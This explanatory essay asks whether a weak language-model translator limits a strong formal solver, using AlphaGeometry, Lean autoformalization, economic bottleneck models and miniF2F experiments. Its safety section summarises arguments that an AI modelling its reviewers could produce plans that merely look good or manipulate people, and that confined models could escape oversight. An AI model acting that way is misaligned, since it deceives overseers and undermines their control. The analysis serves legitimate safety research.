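# Does a Weak Translator Limit a Strong Formal Solver?

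## The two-part design and the question it raises

A restricted-core design is an AI system with two parts, a translator and a formal solver. The translator is a language model that turns a user's request into a statement in a formal language, whose fixed vocabulary and grammar a computer can process exactly, and reports the result back in ordinary language. The solver takes the formal statement and searches for a proof, a plan or an answer. It is the stronger of the two, and its builders keep it human-blind, meaning that they build or train it so that it does not model people, their language or their psychology. Such proposals come from AI safety research, where a common fear is that a very capable system will deceive or manipulate its users.

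The split may make the system less useful. Every request passes through the translator, and if the translator misstates a request, the solver works on the wrong problem, however good the solver is. By this argument, the translator becomes the binding constraint, meaning the part whose improvement would raise the whole system's output most, and improving the solver helps little until the translator improves too. Mathematics is a good place to examine the argument because people have already built translators and solvers there and can score them separately.

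### One request from start to finish

*Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates translation with the theorem that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. The solver is AlphaGeometry2, Google DeepMind's program for competition geometry, and the translator is Gemini, the company's general language model. The team translated several dozen problems by hand as examples, had Gemini translate each new problem five times, and used one more Gemini call to merge the attempts.

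Their request is to prove that the angles at B and C of a triangle ABC are equal, given that AB = AC. The given facts become `triangle a b c; a b = a c`. The goal, which follows a question mark, becomes `eqangle b a b c c b c a`. The eight letters after `eqangle` name four lines, with two letters for each line. The command means that the angle from the first line to the second equals the angle from the third to the fourth, so here the angle from BA to BC equals the angle from CB to CA.

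These are directed angles, meaning that the turn from one line to the next has a direction as well as a size, so letter order matters. If the line ended with `c a c b`, it would be false for every isosceles triangle, because the two base angles open in opposite directions, one clockwise and one anticlockwise. A careless translator might still write it that way because the two halves seem to match better when both name the line to A first. The solver would then search for a proof that does not exist.

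Given the correct line, AlphaGeometry uses two components. A symbolic engine applies a fixed set of deduction rules to the known facts until nothing new follows. If it has not reached the goal by then, a language model inside the solver suggests an extra construction, such as a new point, and the engine resumes. For this theorem, the helpful construction is the midpoint D of BC, as Understanding AI explains in *A DeepMind AI rivals the world's smartest high schoolers at geometry*. Triangles ABD and ACD then have three pairs of equal sides, so they are congruent and the angles at B and C are equal. In the full two-part design, the translator would turn these formal steps into a paragraph for the user. This is usually easier than translating into formal language, according to *Autoformalization in the Era of Large Language Models*, a survey by Weng, Du and colleagues (2025).

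The language model inside the solver is separate from the translator and was trained very differently. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGeometry* describes training the first version on 100 million synthetic examples, without human demonstrations. For AlphaGeometry2, Google DeepMind (2024) based the solver's language model on Gemini but trained it from scratch on about ten times as much synthetic data. This training comes close to producing a human-blind solver, though safety was not the motive. Trinh, Wu and He (2024) explain in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* that they chose synthetic data because translating human proofs into machine-checkable form takes so much work, especially in geometry, that few examples exist to learn from.

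### What the translator has to get right

Statement formalization is the task of writing a problem in a formal language, which is separate from writing the proof in that language. Both parts appear in this complete theorem in Lean, a programming language and proof checker for mathematics: `theorem t (n : Nat) : n + 0 = n := rfl`. Everything before `:=` is the statement, which claims that adding zero to a natural number leaves it unchanged, and `rfl` is the proof. Weng and colleagues explain that proof assistants accept a proof only when the entire script obeys the rules of logic. An accepted proof therefore shows that the statement is true, but not that it is the statement the user had in mind.

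A formal statement is faithful when it means what the original request meant. Chervonyi and colleagues consider faithful translation into a formal language much harder than translation between human languages, because the translator often has to recast a problem in another form and sometimes has to settle an ambiguity in the original, which takes background knowledge and problem-solving skill. A translator for hard mathematics therefore has to be fairly good at mathematics itself, and the two-part design cannot leave all the difficult thinking to the solver.

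Automatic checks catch some unfaithful statements. Weng and colleagues describe a filter, from work on the DeepSeek-Prover model, that discards a statement if it can derive a contradiction from the statement's own assumptions. The altered triangle line would pass that test, since only its goal is wrong, but an attempt to disprove the goal would catch the error. Neither check would help if the translator copied AB = AC from the assumptions into the goal, because the resulting statement would be true and provable in one step, even though it would no longer express the original problem.

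A formal language's coverage is the share of problems in a field that it can express. The first AlphaGeometry had nine basic commands, which covered 66% of the geometry problems set at the International Mathematical Olympiad from 2000 to 2024. Users could not ask it to find an unknown angle or pose a problem about a moving point. Chervonyi and colleagues added commands for both and raised coverage to 88%. The remaining problems involve solid geometry, inequalities, non-linear equations or an arbitrary number of points, and even a perfect translator could not express them in the language.

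Effective accuracy is the share of original requests that end in a correct answer to what the user asked, so it counts both these losses and the solver's own. Developers often quote a solver's score on well-formed formal problems instead, and the dispute is about the gap between the two figures. Useful capability is a broader term for what the whole system can do for its users, including on problems too hard for any existing test.

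### Why keep the strong part human-blind

The idea is older than current language models. *Behaviorist genie*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, describes an AI whose designers prevent it from modelling minds in more detail than an approved list of simple models allows. Such a system might still understand materials and machines extremely well. The entry describes the restriction as very severe, but likely to make a safe version significantly easier to build.

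The fullest argument is in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), by Ramana Kumar, then at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk. Their main concern is how people check an AI's work. They imagine an AI that designs a transit system for a new city. Engineers first run it on invented city data and review its plans, which come with arguments and supporting figures. If the AI has a detailed model of what people approve of, a plan may look good because it suits the reviewers, and a bad plan that looks good may be easier to produce than a good one. If the AI has no such model, a plan that looks good is more likely to be good. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past tests instead of the material, which makes a rising score an increasingly poor measure of what the student knows.

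Kumar and Garrabrant admit that human-blindness does not remove the problem. Over many rounds, engineers who reject bad-looking designs and repair the system that produced them will favour systems whose output passes review. The two argue that this pressure is much weaker than in a system that optimizes against its own model of the reviewers.

Another reason they give is the risk of bugs. If programmers accidentally reverse the sign of an objective, the result is less alarming when the objective concerns abstract puzzles than when it concerns human preferences. They also think a small design change could turn a system that accurately models human psychology into one that uses the model to manipulate people. They add that an AI that correctly encodes human values gives hostile outsiders something to threaten.

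Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, disputed the conclusion in a February 2021 conversation with Garrabrant, published as a transcript in *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021). Shah objected that human-blindness gives up human oversight of the AI's thinking. People can judge an AI by its results alone or also by the steps it took. Feedback on the steps helps them catch bad reasoning early, but it carries a great deal of information about the people who give it, and the AI will learn from that. A team that wants a human-blind system has to forgo such feedback, and its system may reason in ways nobody has examined. Shah granted that a system without human models would be less risky if it were only somewhat smarter than people. Far beyond that level he feared it more, because a system with goals would have reason to acquire resources, and hence to learn about the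 people who hold them.

Garrabrant replied that the two risks are of different kinds and that both deserve work. His reasons had also changed since 2019, and his main one now concerned inspection. He thought people looking inside an AI might learn to tell reasoning about physics from reasoning about humans, but he saw little hope of telling honest modelling of a person from manipulative modelling. The disagreement is therefore largely about how well people can oversee a machine's reasoning, and Shah was far more optimistic about this. Neither thought the human-blind path was likely to succeed.

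If the solver outputs proofs, part of Shah's objection no longer applies. *Provably safe systems* (Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, 2023) points out that people can validate a machine-checkable proof whatever the aims of the AI that found it. They don't need to see its reasoning to trust the theorem. But the checker examines only the proof, so it doesn't protect against other things a powerful solver might do, or against an unfaithful formal statement of the problem.

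*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes STEM AI, the best-known proposal of this family. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and would use transparency tools, which inspect a model's internal workings, to make sure that it considers nothing outside that sandbox. Hubinger does not think the sandbox is sufficient. He expects that the best possible STEM AI would still have goals at odds with people's, so safety depends on training that stops short of that result. A confined model could also create unconfined ones. He considers whether such a system could compete with less restricted ones to be among the proposal's largest open questions.

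STEM AI as Hubinger describes it has no translator, and its problems need not be formal. The restricted-core design narrows the problems and adds a translator, but the translator fits poorly with the original argument. Kumar and Garrabrant want either people alone or systems that do not model people to turn useful tasks into well-specified, human-independent ones. They concede that it is hard to see how to automate this step without human models. In the 2021 conversation, Garrabrant thought it plausible that questions about building a quantum computer could become mathematical questions, but he offered no method for converting them.

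A language model can automate the translation, but it does so by modelling people. The two-part design is then safer only if the translator stays too weak to be dangerous by itself. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) describes a related hazard, in which a larger AI system could exploit flaws in a narrow mathematical tool and give its user answers that are hard to verify. The translator is in the same position between tool and user. If developers can make the system more useful only by making the translator stronger, they also bring back some of the danger that the split was meant to remove. How much the translator limits the solver therefore matters for safety as well as performance.

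### Three things "cap" could mean

The claim that the translator limits the solver can be read in at least three ways, and evidence for one reading can count against another. To separate them, suppose the translator renders 80 of every 100 requests faithfully and the solver solves half of the faithful statements. If unfaithful statements never lead to a correct answer, the system correctly answers 40 of every 100 requests.

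A *hard ceiling* is a level that no solver can pass. With this translator, even a perfect solver cannot get the system beyond 80 on that set of requests. That limit is unwelcome but still far off for a system that now scores 40. It is much more serious if the translator fails mostly on the hard requests. If the translator can handle school problems but cannot write the definitions that a research question needs, a solver that learns to prove research theorems adds nothing, because no such theorem reaches it in a faithful translation.

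*A proportional loss* is milder. Suppose the translator fails on one request in five at every level of difficulty. When the solver improves enough to handle harder problems, users still get four fifths of the gain, so the system's useful capability keeps growing as long as the solver's does. The system still can't succeed on more than 80% of any set of requests, but there is always a harder set on which a better solver improves the results.

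*A shift in returns* concerns where the next unit of effort should go. Raising the example solver from 50% to 55% gains the system 4 points, while raising the translator from 80% to 85% gains 2.5, so the solver is the better target. With the solver at 95%, five more points there still gain 4, but five more for the translator gain 4.75. If each point takes the same effort on either side, improving the translator helps more once the solver's success rate exceeds the translator's. In practice the effort may differ, and an easy gain in the solver can be a better choice than a hard one in the translator well after that point. Under this reading, solver progress still has value.

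An experiment can distinguish a hard ceiling from a proportional loss by keeping the translator fixed and trying stronger and stronger solvers. Under a proportional loss, effective accuracy stays at a constant fraction of the solver's score on correctly stated problems, whatever their difficulty. Under a hard ceiling, that fraction falls as problems get harder, and effective accuracy stops rising while the solver's own score keeps rising. The problems have to be hard enough to leave the solver room to improve, because effective accuracy levels off in both cases once the solver can solve nearly all of them. Testing for a shift in returns requires a different experiment, in which researchers upgrade each part in turn from the same starting point and compare the gains with the costs.

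Both experiments depend on someone checking each formal statement against the request it translates. Otherwise a verified proof of the wrong theorem counts as a success, and the translator looks better than it is.

Solver feedback complicates the arithmetic further. The translator can use a solver's error messages, counterexamples and failed searches to revise its statement. A counterexample to the altered triangle line, for example, could lead it to put the letters back in order. If this works often, a stronger solver raises the share of faithful statements, and the figure of 80 in the example depends on the solver as well as the translator. Researchers can test for this by running the same translator with a weak solver and a strong one and counting the faithful statements after revision. The benefit should be smallest where the wrong statement happens to be provable, because the solver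 then returns a proof and the translator gets no sign of the error.

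## What theory predicts when one part is weaker than the other

The example with 80 faithful requests in every 100 multiplies two success rates. Call the translator's rate t and the solver's rate on faithful statements s. As long as unfaithful statements never produce a correct answer, effective accuracy E is

E = t × s

With the translator's rate t at 0.6, raising the solver's rate s from 0.5 to 0.9 raises E from 0.30 to 0.54, and even a perfect solver would raise it only to 0.60. Raising either rate by a tenth of its value raises E by a tenth, but a solver at 0.9 can improve by at most a ninth, while a translator at 0.6 can improve by two thirds.

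A system can score above t by luck. In *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis*, Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested language models as translators for solvers of logic, constraint and planning problems. They scored the logic problems by the final label, which a formal statement can get right without matching the intended meaning. If there are three equally likely labels and an unfaithful statement gets the right one a third of the time, the system with t = 0.6 and s = 0.9 scores 0.67 instead of 0.54. The extra points come from unfaithful statements, so a score above t is not evidence that the translator no longer matters.

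Averages can also mislead. Suppose half of a test set is easy and half is hard, and the translator and solver each succeed on 90% of the easy problems and 30% of the hard ones. Each then averages 0.6, and multiplying the averages predicts an effective accuracy of 0.36, which a perfect solver would raise by 0.24. The true accuracy is higher, at 0.45, and a perfect solver would add only 0.15, because most of the faithful statements that reach the solver are easy ones, which it usually solves already.

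### When harder tasks are also harder to translate

To allow for this, let t, s and the value v of a correct answer all vary with difficulty d, and let w(d) be the number of requests at each difficulty. The system's useful capability U is then

U = Σ w(d) × v(d) × t(d) × s(d)

summed over all levels of difficulty. A better solver adds value only at the levels where s rises, and the translator's success rate at those levels sets how much of the gain gets through. Its average over all requests may be a poor guide.

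An invented example shows how far the two can diverge. Users send 100 routine requests, 100 hard ones and 100 at research level, and a correct answer is worth 1, 10 and 100 units respectively. The old solver succeeds on 90%, 30% and 0% of faithful statements at these levels, and the new one on 100%, 80% and 30%. An even translator is faithful on 60% of requests at every level. An uneven one also averages 60%, but is faithful on 95% of routine requests, 75% of hard ones and 10% of research-level ones.

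| Translator | Value with the old solver | Value with the new solver |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 390 | 3,900 |
| Even, 60% throughout | 234 | 2,340 |
| Uneven, 95% to 10% | 311 | 995 |

The new solver can provide ten times the value of the old one. With the even translator, users get 60% of the possible value before and after the upgrade, so the value they receive also rises tenfold. With the uneven translator, their share falls from 80% to 26%. The value they receive still triples, a substantial gain, but they miss most of what the new solver could provide.

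Whether such a system eventually stops improving depends on two growth rates. Suppose each step up in difficulty multiplies the total value of the requests at that level by g and multiplies the translator's success rate by r. A solver that masters one more level then adds g × r times as much as it added at the level before. There are three cases:

- If r = 1, the translator is as reliable on hard tasks as on easy ones, which gives the proportional loss.
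- If r is below 1 but g × r is at least 1, the fraction that users receive keeps shrinking while the total keeps growing. With g = 2 and r = 0.9, the translator's success rate falls to about a third of its starting level after ten steps, yet each step still adds 1.8 times as much as the last.
- If g × r is below 1, the gains shrink towards nothing and the total approaches a hard ceiling. With g = 2 and r = 0.4, an endlessly improving solver never gets the system past five times the value of the first level.

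The translator in the last case never fails completely, so there can be a hard ceiling even when every task is possible to translate. The weak point of the calculation is g, because nobody knows how the value of answers grows with their difficulty. If it grows slowly enough, the value gained from solver progress has a limit even with a perfect translator.

The shift in returns needs weaker conditions. At any one level of difficulty, the translator becomes the better investment once s/t exceeds the cost of raising t by a point divided by the cost of raising s by a point. If a point of t costs 1.5 times as much as a point of s, and t = 0.6, this happens when s passes 0.9. By the same reasoning, a better translator adds nothing where s is zero, because the solver can't solve those problems even when they are stated perfectly. The translator therefore becomes the binding constraint only on tasks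 the solver has learned to handle.

### A short conjecture and a long roster

A problem can be easy to translate but extremely hard to solve. Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have failed to prove since 1742, holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. With Lean's standard mathematical library it fits on one line: `∀ n : ℕ, 2 < n → Even n → ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p + q = n`. A student who knows the notation can check it against the English in a minute, so t is close to 1 however hard the proof turns out to be. The proof might need new branches of mathematics, but the solver can build them in the formal language without using the translator. For problems like this, a weak translator does not limit a strong solver.

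Some conjectures are harder to translate. The Hodge conjecture, a famous problem about geometric shapes defined by equations, rests on layers of definitions. The translator has to write any that the library lacks, and an error in one can change the meaning of the statement. Much of this work is needed only once, since later requests can reuse definitions that people have checked. A more persistent difficulty is that many research questions do not begin as precise conjectures. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

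Suppose a hospital wants a monthly staff roster that obeys 200 rules about shifts, qualifications, rest and leave, and an existing solver can fill it in seconds. If the translator gets each rule right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it has only a 13% chance of getting all 200 right. A stronger solver would not raise that chance, but cutting the translator's error rate per rule from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 82%. Vaccarino and colleagues argue more generally that handing the search to a solver shifts the main challenge from solving a problem to translating it faithfully.

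The 13% figure understates the translator's usefulness for rosters because it counts a roster with one wrong rule as worthless. Staff can usually repair such a roster. If each wrong rule reduces a roster's value by a tenth, the same translator's rosters keep 82% of their value on average. A theorem with one wrong assumption may be worth nothing, so errors in long formal statements do more damage in mathematics than in administration.

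A stronger solver can search deeper, while the translator struggles with statements that are long, vague or full of new concepts. The translator therefore sets a hard ceiling only if most of the valuable tasks that need deep search also have statements like these. Verifying a large program against its requirements is probably such a task, but Goldbach's conjecture is easy to translate.

### What a faster solver cannot speed up

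A similar limit applies to time. Suppose a request takes ten hours, two for translating it and checking the translation and eight for the search. A solver ten times faster cuts the total to 2.8 hours, which makes the request 3.6 times faster. A solver a hundred times faster makes it 4.8 times faster. Even an instant solver would leave the two hours of translation and checking, so no solver can make the request more than five times faster.

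This is Amdahl's law. Amdahl (1967), in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*, argued for improving single processors over relying on many processors at once, since some of a program's work has to run in sequence. If a share P of the work becomes N times faster, the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − P) + P/N)

times faster. As N grows, this tends to 1/(1 − P), the limit stated in UMSL's *Moore's Law*, a page from the University of Missouri–St. Louis. Halving the time for translation and checking in the example raises the limit from five to ten.

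The law assumes that users keep asking for the same work, but they may prefer to let the system run for the same ten hours and ask for more. With a solver a hundred times faster, eight hours of search do what used to take 800, so the system does about 80 times as much work in the same day. This gain is possible only if the larger problem takes no longer to translate, which is true of Goldbach's conjecture but not of the roster. The law also covers only the wait for a single request. A company with thousands of requests can run many copies of the translator side by side, though if the slow step is a person reading formal statements, it needs more such people. A speed-up figure has no meaning for a problem that the old solver would never have finished, because the comparison is then between getting an answer and getting none.

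### Weak links in economics

Economists have studied the same structure in production. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, took the name from the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. He considered a product that requires n tasks, and defined a worker's skill q as the expected share of the product's maximum value that survives the worker's performance of a task. Expected output is

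E(y) = k^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × n × B

where k is capital, α governs how much capital contributes, and B is output per worker with one unit of capital when every task goes perfectly. With two tasks and capital held fixed, this is the product t × s times a constant.

Kremer's main result is that skilled workers are matched with each other in equilibrium. Because the skills multiply, a firm whose workers rarely make mistakes gains most from hiring another careful worker. Kremer did not discuss the restricted-core design, but the same result implies that a better translator is worth more to the owner of an excellent solver than to the owner of a mediocre one. Commercial pressure to strengthen the translator would then grow as the solver improves, although the safety argument depends on the translator staying weak.

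A variant of the model in the same paper suggests the opposite. When tasks happen in sequence and workers can catch a mistake before wasting more work on it, the most skilled workers should come last, because an error there destroys the most valuable input. Kremer's example is Rembrandt, whose assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure before he did the face and hands. On this model, it makes sense for a strong solver to follow a weak translator. But someone has to reject bad translations before the solver starts, and an unfaithful formal statement can look just like a faithful one.

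Kremer assumes that mistakes are independent and that quantity cannot replace quality, so two mediocre cooks don't add up to a good one. Later work relaxes the second assumption. Jones (2010), in *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development*, combines inputs with a formula that can make them easy or hard to substitute. For two inputs T and S it becomes

Y = ((T^η + S^η) / 2)^(1/η)

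When η is 1, output is the ordinary average of T and S, and plenty of one input makes up for a lack of the other. As η falls, the scarcer input counts for more. At η = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, √(T × S), and as η goes to minus infinity it becomes the minimum of the two. With T = 1 and S = 100, output is 50.5 at η = 1, 10 at η = 0, about 2 at η = −1, and 1 as η goes to minus infinity. If T stays at 1 and S keeps growing, output grows without limit at η = 1 and η = 0, but never passes 2 at η = −1.

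The product formula corresponds to η = 0, where there is no ceiling. E stops at t only because s is a probability and cannot exceed 1. If we instead measure the solver by something with no upper limit, such as the length of the proofs it can find, and multiply that by the translator's quality, solver progress keeps improving the result indefinitely. A hard ceiling then requires η below zero, meaning that extra solving ability is a poor substitute for good translation.

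Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue in *Past Automation and Future A.I* that η is well below zero for the whole economy. They assume an elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − η), of 0.3, which corresponds to η of about −2.3. They add inputs instead of averaging them, which changes only the scale, so if every task but one had infinite output, total output would equal that of the remaining task. With two inputs that start out equal and an elasticity of 0.3, doubling the solver raises output by 25%, and an infinite solver raises it by 35%. Most of the possible gain comes from the first doubling, so this is the clearest case for saying that a stronger solver adds little.

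Their grounds for 0.3 are indirect. Published estimates of how easily capital replaces labour mostly fall between 0.3 and 0.7, and in their model these are upper limits on the elasticity between tasks. They also note that the share of US business income paid for computers has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0% since 2000 despite enormous growth in computing power, as one would expect if computing is a poor substitute for other inputs. This evidence concerns industries over decades, and nobody has estimated the elasticity for a translator and a solver. Small changes in the elasticity matter. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports an illustrative calculation by Jones in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19%. The formula yields that figure at an elasticity of 0.2, and 35% at 0.3.

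Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the gap between economists' forecasts and those of AI researchers to this assumption about weak links. Jones himself was more cautious in 2010, when he found that complementary inputs often have smaller effects than one might expect because producers find substitutes. Two later models describe one way this happens. In Gans and Goldfarb's *O-Ring Automation*, task qualities multiply as in Kremer's model, but a worker freed from an automated task spends the time on the remaining ones and does them better. In *GATE* (2025), a model of how automation affects growth, bottlenecks are also weaker when labour moves freely to the tasks that machines cannot do. A mathematician with a strong solver could thus stop searching for proofs and spend the day checking formal statements, so a rise in s would raise t.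 The restricted-core design would get this benefit only if people with time to spare help with the translation, or if computing power that the solver no longer needs can improve it.

Jones and Tonetti also estimate how much productivity in American business would have grown if machines had improved at their actual pace but the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950. About 87% of the growth up to 2023 would not have happened, so most of the gain came from using machines on more tasks. By analogy, extending what the formal language can express and what the translator can state may matter more than a better solver for problems that can already be translated.

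### Trying again

Software differs from Kremer's cooks because a second attempt costs almost nothing. If each translation is faithful with chance t and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts is faithful is

1 − (1 − t)^k

With t = 0.6, the chance of at least one correct translation is 0.94 after three attempts and 0.99 after five. A translator that succeeds one time in ten reaches 0.65 after ten attempts and 0.99 after fifty. If the formula held in practice, enough attempts would nearly remove the cap whenever t is above zero.

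Independence between attempts is the easier of its two assumptions to doubt, because a model that misreads a word once is likely to misread it again. Suppose the translator misunderstands the same 30% of requests every time and gets the rest right six times in seven, for an average of 0.6. Five attempts then raise the chance of at least one correct translation to about 0.70, and more attempts can't raise it above 0.70.

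The other assumption is that someone can recognise the faithful statement among the k. Choosing at random gives a faithful statement with probability t, the same as a single attempt. With five independent attempts, the chance that at least three are faithful is 0.68 when t = 0.6 and 0.32 when t = 0.4, so a majority vote helps a good translator a little and hurts a bad one. If the errors are scattered, though, a smaller group of matching correct statements could win. The solver can help with the vote by proving which differently worded statements are equivalent.

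A checker does better than a vote, but its own errors also limit accuracy. Suppose it accepts 90% of faithful statements and 20% of unfaithful ones, and the system retries until the checker accepts something. With t = 0.6, the accepted statement is faithful 87% of the time. With t = 0.1, it is faithful only 33% of the time. Allowing more attempts does not change either figure, because each new attempt may also produce a wrong statement that the checker accepts. The formula 1 − (1 − t)^k is therefore least accurate on the tasks where the translator is weakest. It also assumes a checker that understands the request at least as well as the translator does.

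Using another language model as the checker can do harm, especially when the translator is already good. In experiments by Vaccarino and colleagues, a model that reviewed and rewrote formal statements broke 11.8% of those that had been correct. At that rate, a translator that starts at t = 0.9 loses about 10.6 points, more than the 10 it could gain if the reviewer repaired every faulty statement. At t = 0.6, the reviewer helps if it repairs more than about 18% of the faulty statements.

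### Letting the solver test the translation

A strong solver can test a statement by deriving consequences from it. If the translator leaves `2 < n` out of Goldbach's conjecture, the solver finds that the statement fails for n = 2, and anyone who knows that the conjecture starts at 4 can spot the missing condition. In planning problems, a strong solver can prove that no plan reaches the stated goal. A weak solver misses many of these consequences, so t improves with the solver.

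Vaccarino and colleagues built a repair system called DRAGO that uses checks of this sort. It runs fixed tests on each statement and passes any fault it finds to a language model for repair. It keeps the new version only if the weight of detected faults falls. DRAGO broke 1.3% of the correct statements, against 11.8% for the language-model reviewer, and its final accuracy was 8.7 percentage points higher on average. The solvers were the same throughout, so the gain came from how the system used them. Passing the tests does not prove a statement faithful, but DRAGO leaves any statement that passes unchanged.

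Suppose the solver never rejects a faithful statement and exposes some of the unfaithful ones, after which the translator tries again. With t = 0.6, the accepted statement is faithful 75% of the time if the solver exposes half of the unfaithful ones, and 94% if it exposes nine tenths. If 30% of the wrong statements have no absurd consequences for any solver to find, the limit is 83%. The 30% is invented, and the true figure must vary by field. Ordinary error messages stop helping even sooner because, as Vaccarino and colleagues emphasise, they end as soon as a wrong statement runs without failing.

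A surprisingly quick proof also becomes a less reliable sign of a wrong translation as solvers improve. When a modest solver proves a famous conjecture in a second, its users can be fairly sure that the translation is wrong. They can be much less sure once solvers can settle open problems quickly.

Outside mathematics, recognizing an absurd answer usually takes knowledge that the solver lacks by design. If the translator omits the rule about rest, the solver may return a roster that gives one nurse thirty night shifts in a row. A human-blind solver cannot detect the error because the roster contradicts nothing in the formal statement, so the translator or the hospital has to catch it. Either is more likely to notice thirty night shifts in a finished roster than one rule missing from a formal list of 200, so even here the solver's output can help a weak translator find its mistake.

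## Experiments that change the translator and the solver separately

In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) paired each of two translators with each of five solvers, gave all ten pairs the same problems, and had Lean experts judge whether the formal statements meant the same as the original problems. This is close to the experiment needed to determine whether a weak translator imposes a hard ceiling on a solver or a proportional loss.

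### Two translators crossed with five provers

The problems come from miniF2F, a standard collection of 488 textbook and competition problems, each written in English and in Lean. They are split evenly between a test set and a validation set. Ospanov and colleagues found that the English and Lean statements disagreed for more than half of the problems, and they corrected over 300 of the Lean statements. Their corrected collection has two versions. In v2s, the simplified version, a problem that asks for a number also states the answer, and the system has to prove it correct. In v2c, the competition version, problems from two major contests appear as contestants saw them, so the system has to find the answer, or pick it from a list, before proving it correct.

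The two translators, Herald and Kimina-Autoformalizer, are language models that their developers trained to write Lean statements. The solvers are provers, which are language models that write an entire Lean proof at once. The experiment therefore tests the division of labour and says nothing about human-blindness. For every problem, a translator produced up to 128 statements, of which the team kept one, and each prover then had 32 attempts at a proof. Under the strict scoring, a proof earns nothing if its statement is much easier than the original problem. These are the strict scores on the v2s test set, next to each prover's score on Lean statements that people wrote and checked:

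| Prover | With Herald | With Kimina-Autoformalizer | On human-written statements | Herald ÷ Kimina |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL | 31.1% | 41.8% | 41.0% | 0.74 |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 34.8% | 47.5% | 48.4% | 0.73 |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-7B | 38.9% | 58.6% | 59.0% | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 44.7% | 60.2% | 68.1% | 0.74 |
| Goedel-V2 | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.2% | 0.72 |

Going from the weakest prover to the strongest adds 18.9 points with Herald and 27.9 with Kimina-Autoformalizer. The relative gains are close, at 61% and 67%, as the product formula predicts. The ratio of the two translators' scores, in the last column, is also consistent with the formula. It varies between 0.66 and 0.74, without the steady fall that a hard ceiling would cause.

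A weakness that both translators share would cancel out of that ratio, so the human-written statements are a better baseline. Over the test and validation sets together, pipelines with Herald reached 74% of the prover's own v2s score with the weakest prover and 70% with the strongest. With Kimina-Autoformalizer, the figures were 93% and 92%. The proportions fell more on v2c, from 76% to 66% with Herald and from 91% to 85% with Kimina-Autoformalizer. The extra problems that only a good prover can solve were thus somewhat harder to translate as well, at least when the problem did not give its answer away. Overall, the pipelines lost a roughly constant proportion of the prover's score, slightly more with stronger provers, and their scores were far from a plateau.

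In the table, the weakest prover surprisingly succeeded more often on Kimina-Autoformalizer's statements than on the human-written ones. This can happen because the strict scoring denies credit only for excessive simplification, so a mildly simplified statement still counts in full. That makes all the pipeline scores slightly too high.

The experiment's problems are also fairly easy, and especially easy to translate. Yu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Mathesis*, point out that miniF2F leaves out kinds of problem that are hard to formalize, such as geometry and combinatorics. Experts judged 62.7% of Herald's statements faithful on the original test set. If the share is similar on v2s, a perfect prover could add only a dozen or so points to Herald's 50.0%, and the curve would have to flatten soon after the point where the experiment stopped. The experiment doesn't show whether Herald would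 translate the same share of a harder set faithfully.

People may also have helped the translators. Ospanov and colleagues give two accounts of how a statement was chosen from the 128 attempts. In one, experts kept the first statement that compiled and was faithful, which gives the system a near-perfect checker that a real one would lack. In the other, they reviewed only the first statement that compiled. Herald's translations of the original test set were faithful 55.3% of the time with one attempt and 62.7% with 128. If the attempts had been independent and the checker perfect, the second figure would have been almost 100%, so either nobody searched the other 127 statements or Herald kept making the same mistakes.

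Two translators are also too few to show how accuracy changes with translator quality. Each test set has only 244 problems, so one problem changes accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, and small differences between neighbouring rows mean little.

### How 97% and 69% became 36%

Ospanov and colleagues note that published work reported 97% for the best translator on miniF2F and 69% for the best prover. These multiply to 67%, yet the best complete pipeline reached only about 36%. A pipeline's score depends on which translator and prover are paired, and the abstract doesn't specify the pair behind the 36%. The introduction reports 34.8% for Herald with Kimina-Prover. In the detailed results for the original test set, Herald with Goedel-V2 scores 36.9%, Kimina-Autoformalizer with Kimina-Prover-Distill-7B scores 35.2%, and the best pair, Kimina-Autoformalizer with Goedel-V2, scores 49.2%.

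A model acting as judge approved 97.5% of Herald's translations of the original test set, and Goedel-V2 proved 82.0% of the human-written statements. Multiplying these rates gives an expected score of about 80% for the pair, but the measured score was 36.9%. Experts accepted only 62.7% of the translations, which lowers the expected score to 51%. Roughly two thirds of the shortfall therefore came from the judge overrating the translations, and one third from something else.

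Most of the rest came from the benchmark. In 45 of the 244 test problems, the original Lean statement was far easier than the English one. Goedel-V2 proved 42 of these 45 as originally written and 36 after the team restored their difficulty, while DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL fell from 21 to 10. The published proving scores therefore included credit for easier versions that a faithful translator would not produce. The English statements also had errors, including missing conditions that a translator could hardly guess. After the team corrected both the Lean and the English statements, the score for Herald with Goedel-V2 rose from 36.9% to 50.0% on v2s, although neither model had changed.

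The judge used one model to translate the Lean statement back into English and another to decide whether the result matched the original problem. It often dismissed small differences that changed the meaning. It also scored the translators almost equally, giving Herald 97.5% and Kimina-Autoformalizer 98.4%, while the experts gave them 62.7% and 90.6%. Anyone relying on the judge would have thought that neither translator could be the problem.

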